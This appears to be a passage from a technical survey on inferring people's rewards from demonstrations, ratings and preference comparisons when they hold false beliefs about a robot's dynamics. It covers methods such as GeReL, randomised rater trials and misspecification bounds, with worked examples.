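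When costs aren't quadratic, there is usually no formula for the best action. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024), Straub, Niehues and colleagues train a neural network to choose good actions across many settings of the parameters. "Amortised" means that the heavy computation is done once, during training, and reused in later fits. The method is similar to Kwon and colleagues' controller, but applies to single decisions. It recovers people's perceptual uncertainty, the variability of their actions, their costs and their prior beliefs about what they are likely to see. Those priors aren't believed transition probabilities, and Straub, Niehues and colleagues show that data from some tasks can't separate them from costs. They applied the method to data from three sensorimotor tasks.

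### Forgetting, and thinking only as hard as it pays to

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model how forgetting can give someone a false belief state. Their simulated user has to look at an object in one room, then go to whichever end of a corridor has a matching object. At every step, the user loses each memory of the object with probability θ. The user plans well with whatever memory remains.

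With perfect memory, the user looks once and goes straight to the goal. At θ = 0.4 it looks for longer before leaving, and at 0.7 it sometimes goes back to check. With no memory, it guesses without looking. Zhu and colleagues' method tracks many possible values of θ and, for each one, many possible memories. After each action, it gives more weight to the combinations that made the action likely. After 45 steps, the average error in θ had fallen by 90%. In one example, 0.4 and 0.6 both remained plausible for a while because they led to similar actions.

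They gave the method the true dynamics and assumed that the user knew them. A user with a perfect memory who thought the object might have changed would go back to check, as a forgetful user would, and the method would treat this as forgetting. A reminder of what the user saw could distinguish the two, because it would help the forgetful user but give the other no new information. Zhu and colleagues' simulated assistant already gives such reminders, mostly to users with moderate memory loss. For users who forget almost at once, it suggests an action instead.

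A person might also keep only a rough belief state because a precise one takes too much effort. *Frugal inference for control* models an actor whose objective penalizes every bit of information that its beliefs carry about the world. The actor knows the true dynamics but may choose to keep its beliefs imprecise. An observer who assumes perfect updating could mistake this imprecision for a false belief about how noisy the world is. Raising the stakes should make this actor's beliefs more precise, but it wouldn't by itself correct a false B.

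*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers an observer estimating both what such an actor wants and the penalty it incurs for sensing the world. It describes inverse optimisation as "an ill-posed problem". Neither this approach nor *Frugal inference for control* adds a separate false model of the dynamics. Adding one would give the observer another way to explain the same choices.

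### Can a simple rule pass for rational planning?

Pitkow defends the rationality assumption by pointing out that when an animal's behaviour looks irrational, researchers may not have found the right reason for it. That is a sensible reason to keep looking, but if researchers can attribute every failure to a reason they haven't found, the assumption can never be shown to be wrong. With no limits on the reward or the beliefs, Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies and an observer can describe any actor as optimal. Inverse rational control makes testable predictions only because the researchers choose a limited family of tasks in advance.

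*Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes a task that shows how to test this. Only one of two sites has food at any time, and the food can move to the other site after each attempt. An attempt at the site with food doesn't always yield food. A reward proves that the actor was at the right site, so ten rewards in a row are no better evidence about where the food is than the last one alone. A failure is weaker evidence, because it could be bad luck.

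Suppose the right site gives a reward half the time and the food moves with probability 0.1 after each attempt. The chance that the food is still at the last rewarded site falls to 0.75 after one failure, 0.58 after two and 0.43 after three. If travel carries no penalty, a planner leaves after the third failure. A different actor might add a point for each reward, subtract one for each failure and leave when its score reaches zero.

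| Rewards in a row | Failures before the planner leaves | Failures before the counting actor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 |

If every recorded visit happened to include three rewards, the counting actor would look perfectly rational, and the observer would wrongly conclude that its beliefs were accurate. A visit with one reward or ten would show that it isn't a rational planner, because no false switching rate or travel cost in this family of tasks can make a planner's patience depend on how many rewards came before the last one. In experiments with this task, both mice and people learned to behave like the planner, though people learned much faster. This supports the rationality assumption in that task but doesn't show that either species had the right probabilities.

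The observer could still explain the counting actor as a rational planner by enlarging the family of models. If the actor thinks that some sites keep their food longer than others, ten rewards would suggest a lasting site, and waiting through more failures would be reasonable. Wu and colleagues explicitly allow for such beliefs, including a superstition that two independent boxes are connected. But the two explanations predict different behavior when an experimenter shows the actor that the food has moved. A planner should leave at once, however many rewards it has had, while an actor that only counts would stay until its score ran out.

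A more general test is to fit a model to some conditions and use it to predict another. Straub and colleagues did this with the finger-tracking data, in which the target's jumps came in five sizes. They fitted each model to four sizes and tested it on the fifth. The model with false beliefs predicted the fifth better than the other models did, and its estimates of visual noise were more consistent. This is better evidence than a close fit to one condition, although a rule of thumb that worked for all five sizes could pass the same test.

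Changing the payoffs, like changing the traveller's prize, is a test that is harder to pass by luck, because the fitted B should stay the same. Sohn and Jazayeri's switch between matched priors and costs is another such test. An experimenter can also secretly change the controls, as on a catch trial, and the monkey's first movements should then miss in the direction the fitted model predicts.

Researchers should also compare the best-fitting rational actor with a flexible model that predicts actions from the recent past and assumes nothing about beliefs or rewards, because even the best-fitting rational actor can still be a poor match. If the flexible model predicts new trials much better, the subject's behavior depends on something the rational models leave out, which could be another false belief or a rule that involves no planning.

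## Learning reward from people who judge a robot they misunderstand

Most of the methods so far learn from what a person does. But someone who can't demonstrate a robot's task may still be able to rate the robot's attempts, or choose the better of two. The true dynamics T then describe what happens when the robot acts, and the believed dynamics B describe what the rater thinks will happen. A rater with a false B may mark the robot down for failing to do something it can't do.

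*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum that gets stuck on slippery hardwood. It cleans everything except the hardwood-floored living room, and an owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating. False beliefs can also make a rating too high. If the robot gets stuck in the living room and slowly cleans it, an owner who thinks its job is to clean one room at a time may be satisfied.

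### A sensible detour that gets a bad mark

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to the kitchen. The delivery is worth 10 to the rater, and she loses 1 for every minute it takes. The direct route takes two minutes and crosses a thick rug, while a detour through the living room takes five minutes. She thinks the robot can cross the rug, but the rug would jam its wheels. A stuck robot is worth 0 to her.

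The robot takes the detour. Suppose her mark out of 10 is ten times the probability, under the soft-optimal rule, that she would have chosen the same route.

| | Value of direct route | Value of detour | Mark for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater thinks the robot can cross the rug | 8 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rater knows it can't | 0 | 5 | 9.9 |
| Observer wrongly assumes she knows it can't | 0 | −3 | 0.5 |

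To explain the low mark, the observer has to conclude that the detour is worth −3 to her instead of 5, as the last row shows. The observer therefore infers that having the robot in her living room is worth −8 to her. A robot that plans with this reward will drive onto the rug, because the detour now seems worse than getting stuck.

### Estimating reward and belief from ratings

Gong and Zhang's method is called Generalized Reward Learning with biased beliefs about domain dynamics (GeReL). The robot performs random behaviours, and a person rates each one. From these ratings, the method estimates the person's reward function and B together. The reward for a state is a weighted sum of known features, with weights *w*. B has a separate set of probabilities for each state and action.

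The method assumes that the rater imagines how the robot ought to behave, given R and B, and compares the real behaviour with that. For a behaviour with *n* steps, the expected rating is

expected rating = highest mark × [π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n)

Here π is the policy the rater would expect from the robot, with some randomness in its choices. The *n*th root keeps a long behaviour from getting a lower rating just because it is long. Real ratings vary around this value with bell-shaped noise.

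This is a strong assumption about how people give marks. If two moves are equally good, π gives each a probability of at most 0.5, so a faultless robot that faces such a choice at every step can't score more than 5 out of 10. A real rater probably wouldn't mark a robot down for having a second good option. The root also makes a serious disagreement count for less when the robot takes more steps that the rater agrees with. If the parcel robot's detour includes four more steps, each with a probability of 0.95 under the rater's policy, its mark rises from 0.5 to 5.2.

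It would be too slow to calculate the exact probability of every combination of reward and belief, so Gong and Zhang use variational inference, which replaces a complicated distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Their family, *q*, has a bell-shaped distribution for the reward weights and a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, for each row of B. The method then repeats these steps:

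1. Draw several pairs of *w* and B from the current *q*.
2. Work out the policy that the rater would expect under each pair.
3. Predict the ratings and compare them with the real ones.
4. Adjust *q* to favour the pairs that predicted well.

The adjustments increase the average, over pairs drawn from *q*, of

log P(ratings | w, B) + log P(w) + log P(B) − log q(w) − log q(B)

The first term favours pairs that explain the ratings, and the other terms keep *q* close to the priors, P(w) and P(B). Gradients estimated from a few samples are noisy, so the method subtracts a correction that averages to zero and cancels some of the noise.

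The simpler family treats reward and belief as independent, but the difficulty lies in how they trade off. In the bridge example, the fearful traveller's pair of values for risk and L explains the detours as well as the mistaken traveller's pair does, but swapping their values of L gives two pairs that explain the detours badly. A distribution that treats risk and L as independent can't include both good pairs without also including the bad ones, so the fit tends to settle near one good pair. Gong and Zhang also fix the spread of the reward weights in advance. The result can therefore look more certain than the ratings justify.

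### Reversed controls and a coffee robot

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on a 7-by-7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One simulated rater thought that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed, and another had all four directions mixed up. They compared GeReL with a version of Herman and colleagues' joint estimator, SERD, adapted to ratings, and with two methods that assumed the rater knew T. One was a version of GeReL, and the other was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which received demonstrations from the simulated person instead of ratings.

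The table gives the distance of each estimate from the truth, so lower is better.

| Method | Reward, up and down reversed | Belief, up and down reversed | Reward, all directions mixed up | Belief, all directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Adapted SERD | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL, assuming T | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Maximum entropy, assuming T | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

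With up and down reversed, the rewards inferred by methods that assumed T shifted towards the opposite of the true reward. GeReL recovered the beliefs almost exactly and found the right pattern of rewards, although its reward error was about half that of the same method with T. Adapted SERD also found the right pattern, but with larger errors, which Gong and Zhang attribute to the soft Bellman equation smoothing the rewards. The simulated ratings were generated from the true reward and the false belief, with the bell-shaped noise that GeReL assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the inference can work when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that people give ratings this way.

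Gong and Zhang then asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain it can use an umbrella, but holding one makes it more likely to spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, both performing the same seven behaviours. They recruited 20 people per group online and kept 12 in each after excluding careless responses.

Before seeing any behaviour, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale. They thought an umbrella was more likely to make the humanoid spill than the wheeled robot (3.58 compared with 2.92), although the experimenters had set the humanoid to spill less. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83). GeReL's estimates from the ratings generally matched both differences, while the version that assumed T got the second backwards.

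This is encouraging because the answers provide a check that doesn't rely on the ratings. But the check covers only which robot has the higher value, and random guessing would get the direction of both differences right a quarter of the time. The robot's appearance changed both what people wanted and what they believed, so the experiment can't show that a change in belief alone changes people's ratings.

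A later dissertation, *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022), extended the approach from ratings to choices between pairs of behaviours. It tested the approach with simulated people on tasks including navigation, Lunar Lander and walking robots.

### A randomised trial of feedback under false beliefs

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of belief separately in a randomised trial of 211 people, changing what participants believed while keeping the goal the same. They presented the trial in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* at the IJCAI-ECAI conference in August 2026. Earlier work on reward learning had mostly assumed that false beliefs about dynamics distort feedback in tasks with many steps.

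Participants helped an elf called Elfie plan a route to a cookie across 6-by-12 grids full of holes. The researchers computed the best routes for stable ground, where Elfie never slips, and for slippery ground, where she has a one in three chance of slipping towards a hole whenever she steps on a square beside it. Each step reduced the reward by 1 and each fall reduced it by 100. On slippery ground, a step beside a hole therefore reduced the reward by about 33 on average, so a long detour was worth taking to avoid one.

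All participants first saw pictures of both dry grass and ice, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to maps with one or the other. As a baseline, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two routes, one beside the holes and one away from them, and drew some routes of their own. The researchers then told each person, at random, either to relax because the ground was stable and edges were safe, or to be careful because the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes.

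Participants rated the risk again, then gave three kinds of feedback in random order, each on five maps. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that made Elfie stop and replan. They never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results.

To score the feedback, Shaheen and colleagues measured how far each route was from the best route under each set of rules:

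score = (distance from stable route + 125 − distance from slippery route) / 2

The distance measure aligns two routes before comparing them. The distance between a straight route and one that follows the edge of the map is 125. A high score means the person gave feedback suited to slippery ground. A route at a distance of 80 from the stable route and 20 from the slippery one scores 92.5, and swapping the distances gives 32.5.

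The table shows the effect of the danger message compared with the safe one, in standard deviations. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| | Grass pictures | Ice pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of message on rated risk | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Change in feedback per unit of rated risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect on feedback through rated risk | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| Remaining effect of message on feedback | 0.48 | 0.66 |

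Adding the last two rows gives a total effect of about one standard deviation with either set of pictures. Changes in rated risk account for about 55% of the effect with grass and 33% with ice.

Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the trial is strong evidence that describing the dynamics differently changes people's feedback. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions do this by changing what people believe, because the risk ratings were not randomized. Two people who read the same message might differ in both rated risk and feedback because one is generally more cautious. Adjusting for the baseline answers reduces this problem but may not remove it.

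The remaining effect has several possible explanations. A single five-point question is a rough measure of belief, so the rated risk may not capture all of the effect of belief. Participants may also have done what they thought the experimenters wanted, although Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose. Finally, "BE CAREFUL!" may have made falling seem worse as well as more likely. The stated goal stayed the same, but the researchers didn't measure how much people disliked falling.

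They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback and concluded that switching from one to another wouldn't avoid the problem. The warning is reasonable, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that all three are equally affected. The 95% interval for the difference between grass and ice runs from an effect 0.64 larger with grass to one 0.10 smaller, so the pictures could also matter quite a lot.

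Most participants were undergraduates, and 97% had links to Arizona State University. The messages were also much blunter than most real misunderstandings. The biggest limitation for reward learning is that Shaheen and colleagues measured only the effect on feedback, so the trial doesn't show how wrong a reward inferred from that feedback would be or whether GeReL could correct it.

Letting people watch the robot might correct their beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious user who underestimates the robot may never let it try the action that would prove them wrong. The parcel robot's owner overestimates her robot, and letting it try the rug once would probably correct her.

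### Raters who misjudge the robot's skill

A rater can understand the physics but be wrong about how well the robot will act. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's preferences between examples of its behaviour. In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who prefers it may be training a car that will later swerve off the cliff.

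In the model, people judge each action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as they expect it to. The simulations varied both how often the agent moved at random and how often the rater thought it did. When the agent never moved at random, a rater who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, and a rater who put the rate at 50% led to 3.47. When the true rate was 50%, the correct rater led to −7.36 and one who expected no random moves led to −8.45. But at a true rate of 10%, the rater who expected no random moves led to a higher return than the correct one, 3.11 against 1.47.

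Dandekar and colleagues also showed people a video of a self-driving car either driving well or crashing, then asked them to choose between faster and more cautious drives. Each group had 46 people, and those who saw the crash preferred caution more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers people gave with extreme confidence.

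Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them its current behaviour. The examples should be representative, because a selection that hid failures could steer people's answers. For the parcel robot, telling the rater about the rug would raise the mark for the detour from 0.5 to 9.9. They haven't yet tested whether such briefings improve a system trained on real people's preferences.

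### Whether ratings reveal more than demonstrations

Under Gong and Zhang's formula, ratings depend on the reward and B only through the policy π. An observer can therefore learn no more than π from even unlimited ratings, and could also learn π from unlimited demonstrations of that policy. At the prize where the fearful and mistaken travellers choose alike, they would also give the same ratings, so the observer would still need extra information to tell them apart.

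Gong and Zhang accept that estimating B makes the ambiguity worse, and that their method relies on its priors to resolve it. They also argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies only when the planner is unknown, whereas GeReL fixes the planner in advance. Fixing the planner excludes the absurd ones, but the estimates then depend on the assumed planner and rating formula being right.

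Ratings have a practical advantage in that they can cover behaviour the person would rarely choose. The parcel robot's owner would take the detour less than 5% of the time, so an observer might need dozens of demonstrations to see it once, but she can rate it straight away. However, low marks are hard to tell apart. If she valued the detour at 5 less than the direct route instead of 3 less, her mark would fall only from 0.5 to 0.1, and ordinary variation in her marks could hide the difference.

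Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show that judgements can reveal more if people judge outcomes. In their model, a person scores a short clip by adding the rewards in it to V(s), the value they expect to follow from its final state:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

The observer estimates *r* and V together from the person's choices. V doesn't have to be accurate, so it can include the person's false beliefs about the future and keep them from distorting the estimate of *r*.

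Suppose the parcel robot's owner compares a clip of the robot getting stuck on the rug with a clip of it completing the detour. If she judges outcomes and accepts that the robot is stuck for good, she prefers the detour by 5. If she judges decisions using her original beliefs, driving onto the rug was the best choice, better than the detour by 3, so she prefers the clip in which the robot gets stuck. GeReL's formula treats her as judging decisions, because it contains the robot's actions but not their results. But she would probably learn from the first clip that the robot can't cross the rug. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to allow for this kind of learning.

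The outcome model was tested on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who shared a goal. One wrongly believed that a robot leaving one side of the grid would reappear on the other. The method recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that ended in the same square was faster, because V then cancels out.

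This helps an observer who needs only the reward. It gives much less information about B, because the grid has 25 values of V but 600 free transition probabilities even for a robot with only one action. An observer who also wants to learn B could separately ask people which clip is more realistic, as *RENEW* does.

The advantage also disappears if people judge decisions. Marklund and Van Roy show that even the outcome model can learn the wrong reward if a person with false beliefs compares each action with the one they think is best. Existing experiments don't show which kind of judgement people make. Shaheen and colleagues' participants saw only plans, so they had to predict the outcomes from their beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues' participants saw completed drives, but the faster car finished further along the road, so they may have expected different things to happen after each drive.

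A better test would show people two completed walks that take the same number of steps and end at Elfie's cookie, one beside the holes and one away from them. The experimenter would tell half the participants that the ground is slippery. If people judge only outcomes, the warning shouldn't affect their choices. If those who think the ground is slippery still rate the walk beside the holes lower, they are judging the decision, and an observer would need to know what they believe before inferring what they want.

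## How errors about beliefs carry over to the inferred reward

An observer will rarely know exactly what a traveller or a rater believes, so it matters how wrong the observer can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. The two travellers discussed earlier both take the detour 88% of the time when the prize is 10 and the detour lowers their reward by 4. The mistaken traveller thinks the risk of falling is 0.30 and has a dislike of falling, L, of 10. The fearful traveller knows the risk is 0.05 and has an L of 110. A companion wants to send each of them by the better route. At the true risk, the bridge is better for anyone whose L is below 70.

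Both travellers' choices show that q(10 + L) is 6, so a companion who estimates the believed risk as q̂ will infer that L is 6/q̂ − 10. For the mistaken traveller, any q̂ above 0.075 gives an L below 70, which leads to the right advice. The companion can be wrong about her believed risk by a factor of three or four and still help her. But a companion who assumes that she knows the true risk will advise her against the bridge.

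The accuracy the observer needs therefore depends on the decision. Several researchers have looked for more general limits on how much an error about a person can distort the inferred reward, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

### A small error that ruins the inference

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a nearly correct model of how someone chooses always leads to a nearly correct reward. The reward has unknown parameters θ, with true values θ*. The person follows a policy π*, but the observer assumes a different policy, π̃, and picks the parameters θ̃ that make the recorded actions most probable under π̃.

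They measure the error in the observer's model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π*/π̃) over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the observer predicts every probability correctly, and grows when the person often does things the observer thought unlikely.

They first show that for any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person whose policy is as close as you like to the observer's model in every state, but whose reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from unusual actions.

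In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 1 like high numbers, and people with θ near 0 like low ones. The observer sees a person choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But this person has θ near 0 and greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's policy almost matches the model's, yet the only recorded action falls inside it.

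Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the person's quirk would have to affect exactly the recorded actions. A false belief about dynamics usually changes many choices at once, so it is unlikely to affect only those actions.

### When the error stays bounded

Their second result adds a condition, called strong log-concavity. The log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected error then has a limit:

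E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between π* and π̃ at θ*

The average on the right covers the states that the person actually visits.

With unlimited data, the observer's model at the true reward θ* fits the choices worse than the person's real policy does, and the KL divergence measures this gap. No model can fit better than the real policy, so moving from θ* to θ̃ can improve the fit by at most the gap. Because of the curvature, moving a distance d from θ* to θ̃ must improve the fit by at least cd²/2, so d² is at most 2/c times the divergence. This argument requires curvature only in the observer's own model, which the observer can check.

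The condition can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid where moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The condition also fails when the reward can change without changing any choice, because the curvature in that direction is zero. They rule out this second problem by assuming that the choices identify the reward.

### Why errors in predicted choices matter more than errors in dynamics

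For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues also limit the policy divergence itself:

average KL divergence ≤ 2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest total difference between the believed transition probabilities and the ones the observer assumes. In their grid experiments, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a γ of 0.98, the number multiplying Δ is 100,000. An error of one percentage point in the chance of going astray makes Δ 0.02, so the limit on the divergence is 2,000. For comparison, the divergence is only about 2.5 when a traveller takes the detour 99.3% of the time and the observer predicted 7.6%. The formula shows that the divergence shrinks with the error in the dynamics, but it is far too loose to tell an observer how accurate to be.

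In the earlier bridge calculation, underestimating the believed risk by 0.01 distorted L far more for the fearful traveller than for the mistaken one. The table shows how the same error affects the predicted choices.

| | Fearful traveller | Mistaken traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Believed risk | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Observer's estimate | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Actual detours | 88% | 88% |
| Detours predicted from her true L | 69% | 86% |
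| Policy divergence | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Error in inferred L | 30 | 0.7 |

An error about beliefs distorts the inferred reward only by changing the choices the observer predicts. For the fearful traveller, an error of 0.01 is a fifth of the believed risk and is multiplied by a large loss, so the predicted choices change a lot. The policy divergence reflects this change, but the error in the dynamics does not, because it is the same for both travellers.

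The squared error in L is about 1,900 times larger for the fearful traveller, but the divergence is only about 46 times larger. Most of the remaining difference comes from c, which is about 50 times smaller for her because a change in L barely affects the predicted choices when the observer thinks falls are rare.

Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in three 8-by-4 grids. The actor could head past lava for a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went wrong 30% of the time, but the actor thought this happened less often and so took risks to reach the goal. The observer inferred the goal's value by assuming that the actor knew the true chance. In all three grids, the reward error was small when the policy divergence was small. In one grid the reward error rose especially fast as the actor's beliefs got worse, but the divergence did too, so it predicted the reward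 error better than the error in the actor's beliefs did.

This is a favourable test because the observer had to infer only one number, knew it was between 1 and 4, and worked from exact choice probabilities instead of a limited sample. The results were similar in a version of Lunar Lander where the simulated pilot misjudged the thrusters and the observer had to infer the landing pad's location.

Hong and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate 10 people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As they mixed more of this policy into the observer's model, the error in the inferred reward fell. This is encouraging, but each step added some of the exact policy that generated the data, which someone improving a model of real people would not have.

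To use the bound, an observer also has to know the divergence at the true reward. A good fit to the recorded choices isn't evidence that this divergence is small, because a model that assumes the true risk fits the mistaken traveller's choices perfectly with an L of 110. The observer could discover that the model predicts her choices badly only by using tasks with known rewards.

### What a wrong transition model rules out

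Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more pessimistic result by requiring a guarantee that holds for every possible reward. Let f_D(R) be the policy of someone who wants R and plans with dynamics D. The person wants R* and plans with B, but the observer assumes that they plan with T. The observer then finds a reward R̂ that explains the person's choices, so that f_T(R̂) = f_B(R*).

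The theorem applies if a person's choices depend only on the average reward they expect from each action, and not on how that reward is divided among the possible outcomes. This is true of soft-optimal choice. In symbols, the condition is that f_D(R₁) = f_D(R₂) whenever

Σ D(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ D(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

for every state and action. If this holds for both T and B, and T differs from B at all, then

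f_T(R̂) = f_B(R*) does not guarantee that R̂ and R* have the same optimal policies

in any environment. By contrast, an observer who is wrong only about the noise level in soft-optimal choices still ranks all policies correctly.

Suppose a traveller believes the risk of falling from the bridge is 0.30, and values a safe crossing at 10 and a fall at −20. The bridge is then worth 1 to her on average. It would also be worth 1 if she valued both outcomes at 1, and she would make the same choices. But at the true risk of 0.05, the bridge is worth 8.5 under the first reward and 1 under the second. With a detour worth 6, she should take the bridge under the first reward but the detour under the second. Even an observer who knows her beliefs exactly can't tell from these trips alone which reward is hers. Knowing that she values a safe crossing at 10 would identify the first reward as hers.

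Skalse and Abate point out two limits to their theorem. It requires the optimal policies to be exactly the same, and they expect that nearly correct dynamics would give similar policies. It also might not hold if the observer can rule out most rewards in advance.

Skalse and Abate addressed the first limit in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies the same way. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can still lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

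They also criticise the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used. Doubling every reward changes that distance without changing what anyone prefers. Two reward functions with tiny values can also be close together yet rank all policies in opposite orders. The objection is good in general, but it matters less for Hong and colleagues' grids, where the waypoint's fixed value of 1 sets the scale.

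The two groups' results are compatible. If a person could want anything, some changes to the reward leave every choice the same, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't limit the error in the inferred reward. The bound is useful when the observer can describe what the person might want with a few numbers, each of which affects the person's choices.

### When the learner has the wrong dynamics

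Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study errors in the learning system's model of the dynamics, not in the model held by the person giving feedback. People compare pairs of action sequences in a world whose state the system can't see. The system estimates the transition and observation probabilities, uses these estimates to reconstruct a belief state at each step, and fits a reward to the comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the comparisons follow from belief states calculated with the true probabilities.

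Their upper bound on the reward error is the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The second is roughly proportional to √ε, where ε is an upper bound on the average error in the reconstructed belief states. Four times as many comparisons would halve the first term but leave the second almost unchanged. Halving the second would require reducing ε to about a quarter of its value.

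The guarantee also requires errors in the belief state to fade. Zolnouri and Cayci define

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

and require α to be below 1. Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the world starts from different states, and κ_Φ does the same for observations. Consider the food box that refills with probability 0.1 and keeps its food until the monkey takes it. If its light is red two-thirds of the time when there is food and one-third of the time when there isn't, κ_P is at most 0.1 and κ_Φ is 0.67. That makes α at least 1.8, so the theorem doesn't cover even this simple box. The system might still work there, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict when the world changes slowly.

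Their result doesn't cover raters with false beliefs. The 2026 randomised trial found that these raters' feedback shifts with what they have heard about the dynamics. Perfecting the system's own model would remove the second part of the error, but the rater's mistake would remain in the inferred reward.

### Learning how people plan

An observer could learn from examples how people turn what they want into actions, instead of modelling their beliefs. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who wrongly blames short-sightedness might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An observer who learned the student's way of planning from data would not have to guess which bias the student has.

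Shah and colleagues trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. To infer an unknown reward, they held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's policy matched the person's. They tried two ways of training it:

- With known rewards, the network learned from 7,000 policies whose rewards were given, and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000.
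- Without known rewards, it first learned to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies. It then adjusted its planning and its estimates of the rewards together, using 8,000 policies from the biased person.

Each simulated person moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. An overconfident person overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and an underconfident person underestimated it. The table shows the share of the possible reward that a planner would collect by using the inferred reward. The last column comes from an exact planner that assumed the person knew the true dynamics.

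| Simulated person | Learned, known rewards | Learned, no known rewards | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Overconfident | 82.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Underconfident | 86.7% | 88.5% | 98.9% |
| Accurate, noisy | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
| Underconfident, noisy | 91.2% | 92.4% | 92.1% |

When choices weren't noisy, ignoring the false beliefs barely lowered the score, while using a learned planner lowered it by around 10 points or more. The exact planner failed badly with the noisy overconfident person, but equally badly with a noisy person whose beliefs were accurate, so noise alone can explain that failure. A planner can also score well just by finding the best square, even if the other inferred rewards are wrong.

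Across all twelve simulated people, including some who were short-sighted or gave in to temptation, the learned planners averaged 89.5% with known rewards and 86.4% without. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when trained to assume noisy rationality and 67.0% when trained to assume perfect choices. Learning a person's biases helped on average, but the networks would have to improve to match exact planning where its assumptions were right.

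When the rewards were unknown, the method depended on starting from optimal planning. When Shah and colleagues left out that step, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the possible total. This version was still the best at predicting what the overconfident person would do when the walls moved, with 72.8% of actions correct, compared with 63.7% for the version that started from optimal planning. Choosing between the two by prediction accuracy alone would therefore have favored the one with the useless reward.

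### Learning the reward directly

Schwarzer and colleagues tested their network, which infers reward directly from behaviour, on Shah and colleagues' grids. It matched or beat the learned planner with known rewards for every simulated person, and came close to the maximum score. They suggest that with 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards, built-in knowledge of planning may be unnecessary.

The amount of data needed depends on the task. In a simulated task where a robot only had to reach a target, demonstrators circled the wrong place. With 80 training tasks and 100 reward-labelled states in each, a robot trained on the inferred reward closed 50% of the distance to the target. With 1,000 labelled states per task it closed 79%, and with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 states it closed 93%. When the labelled states left out places the robot could explore, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the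 robot could exploit without doing the task.

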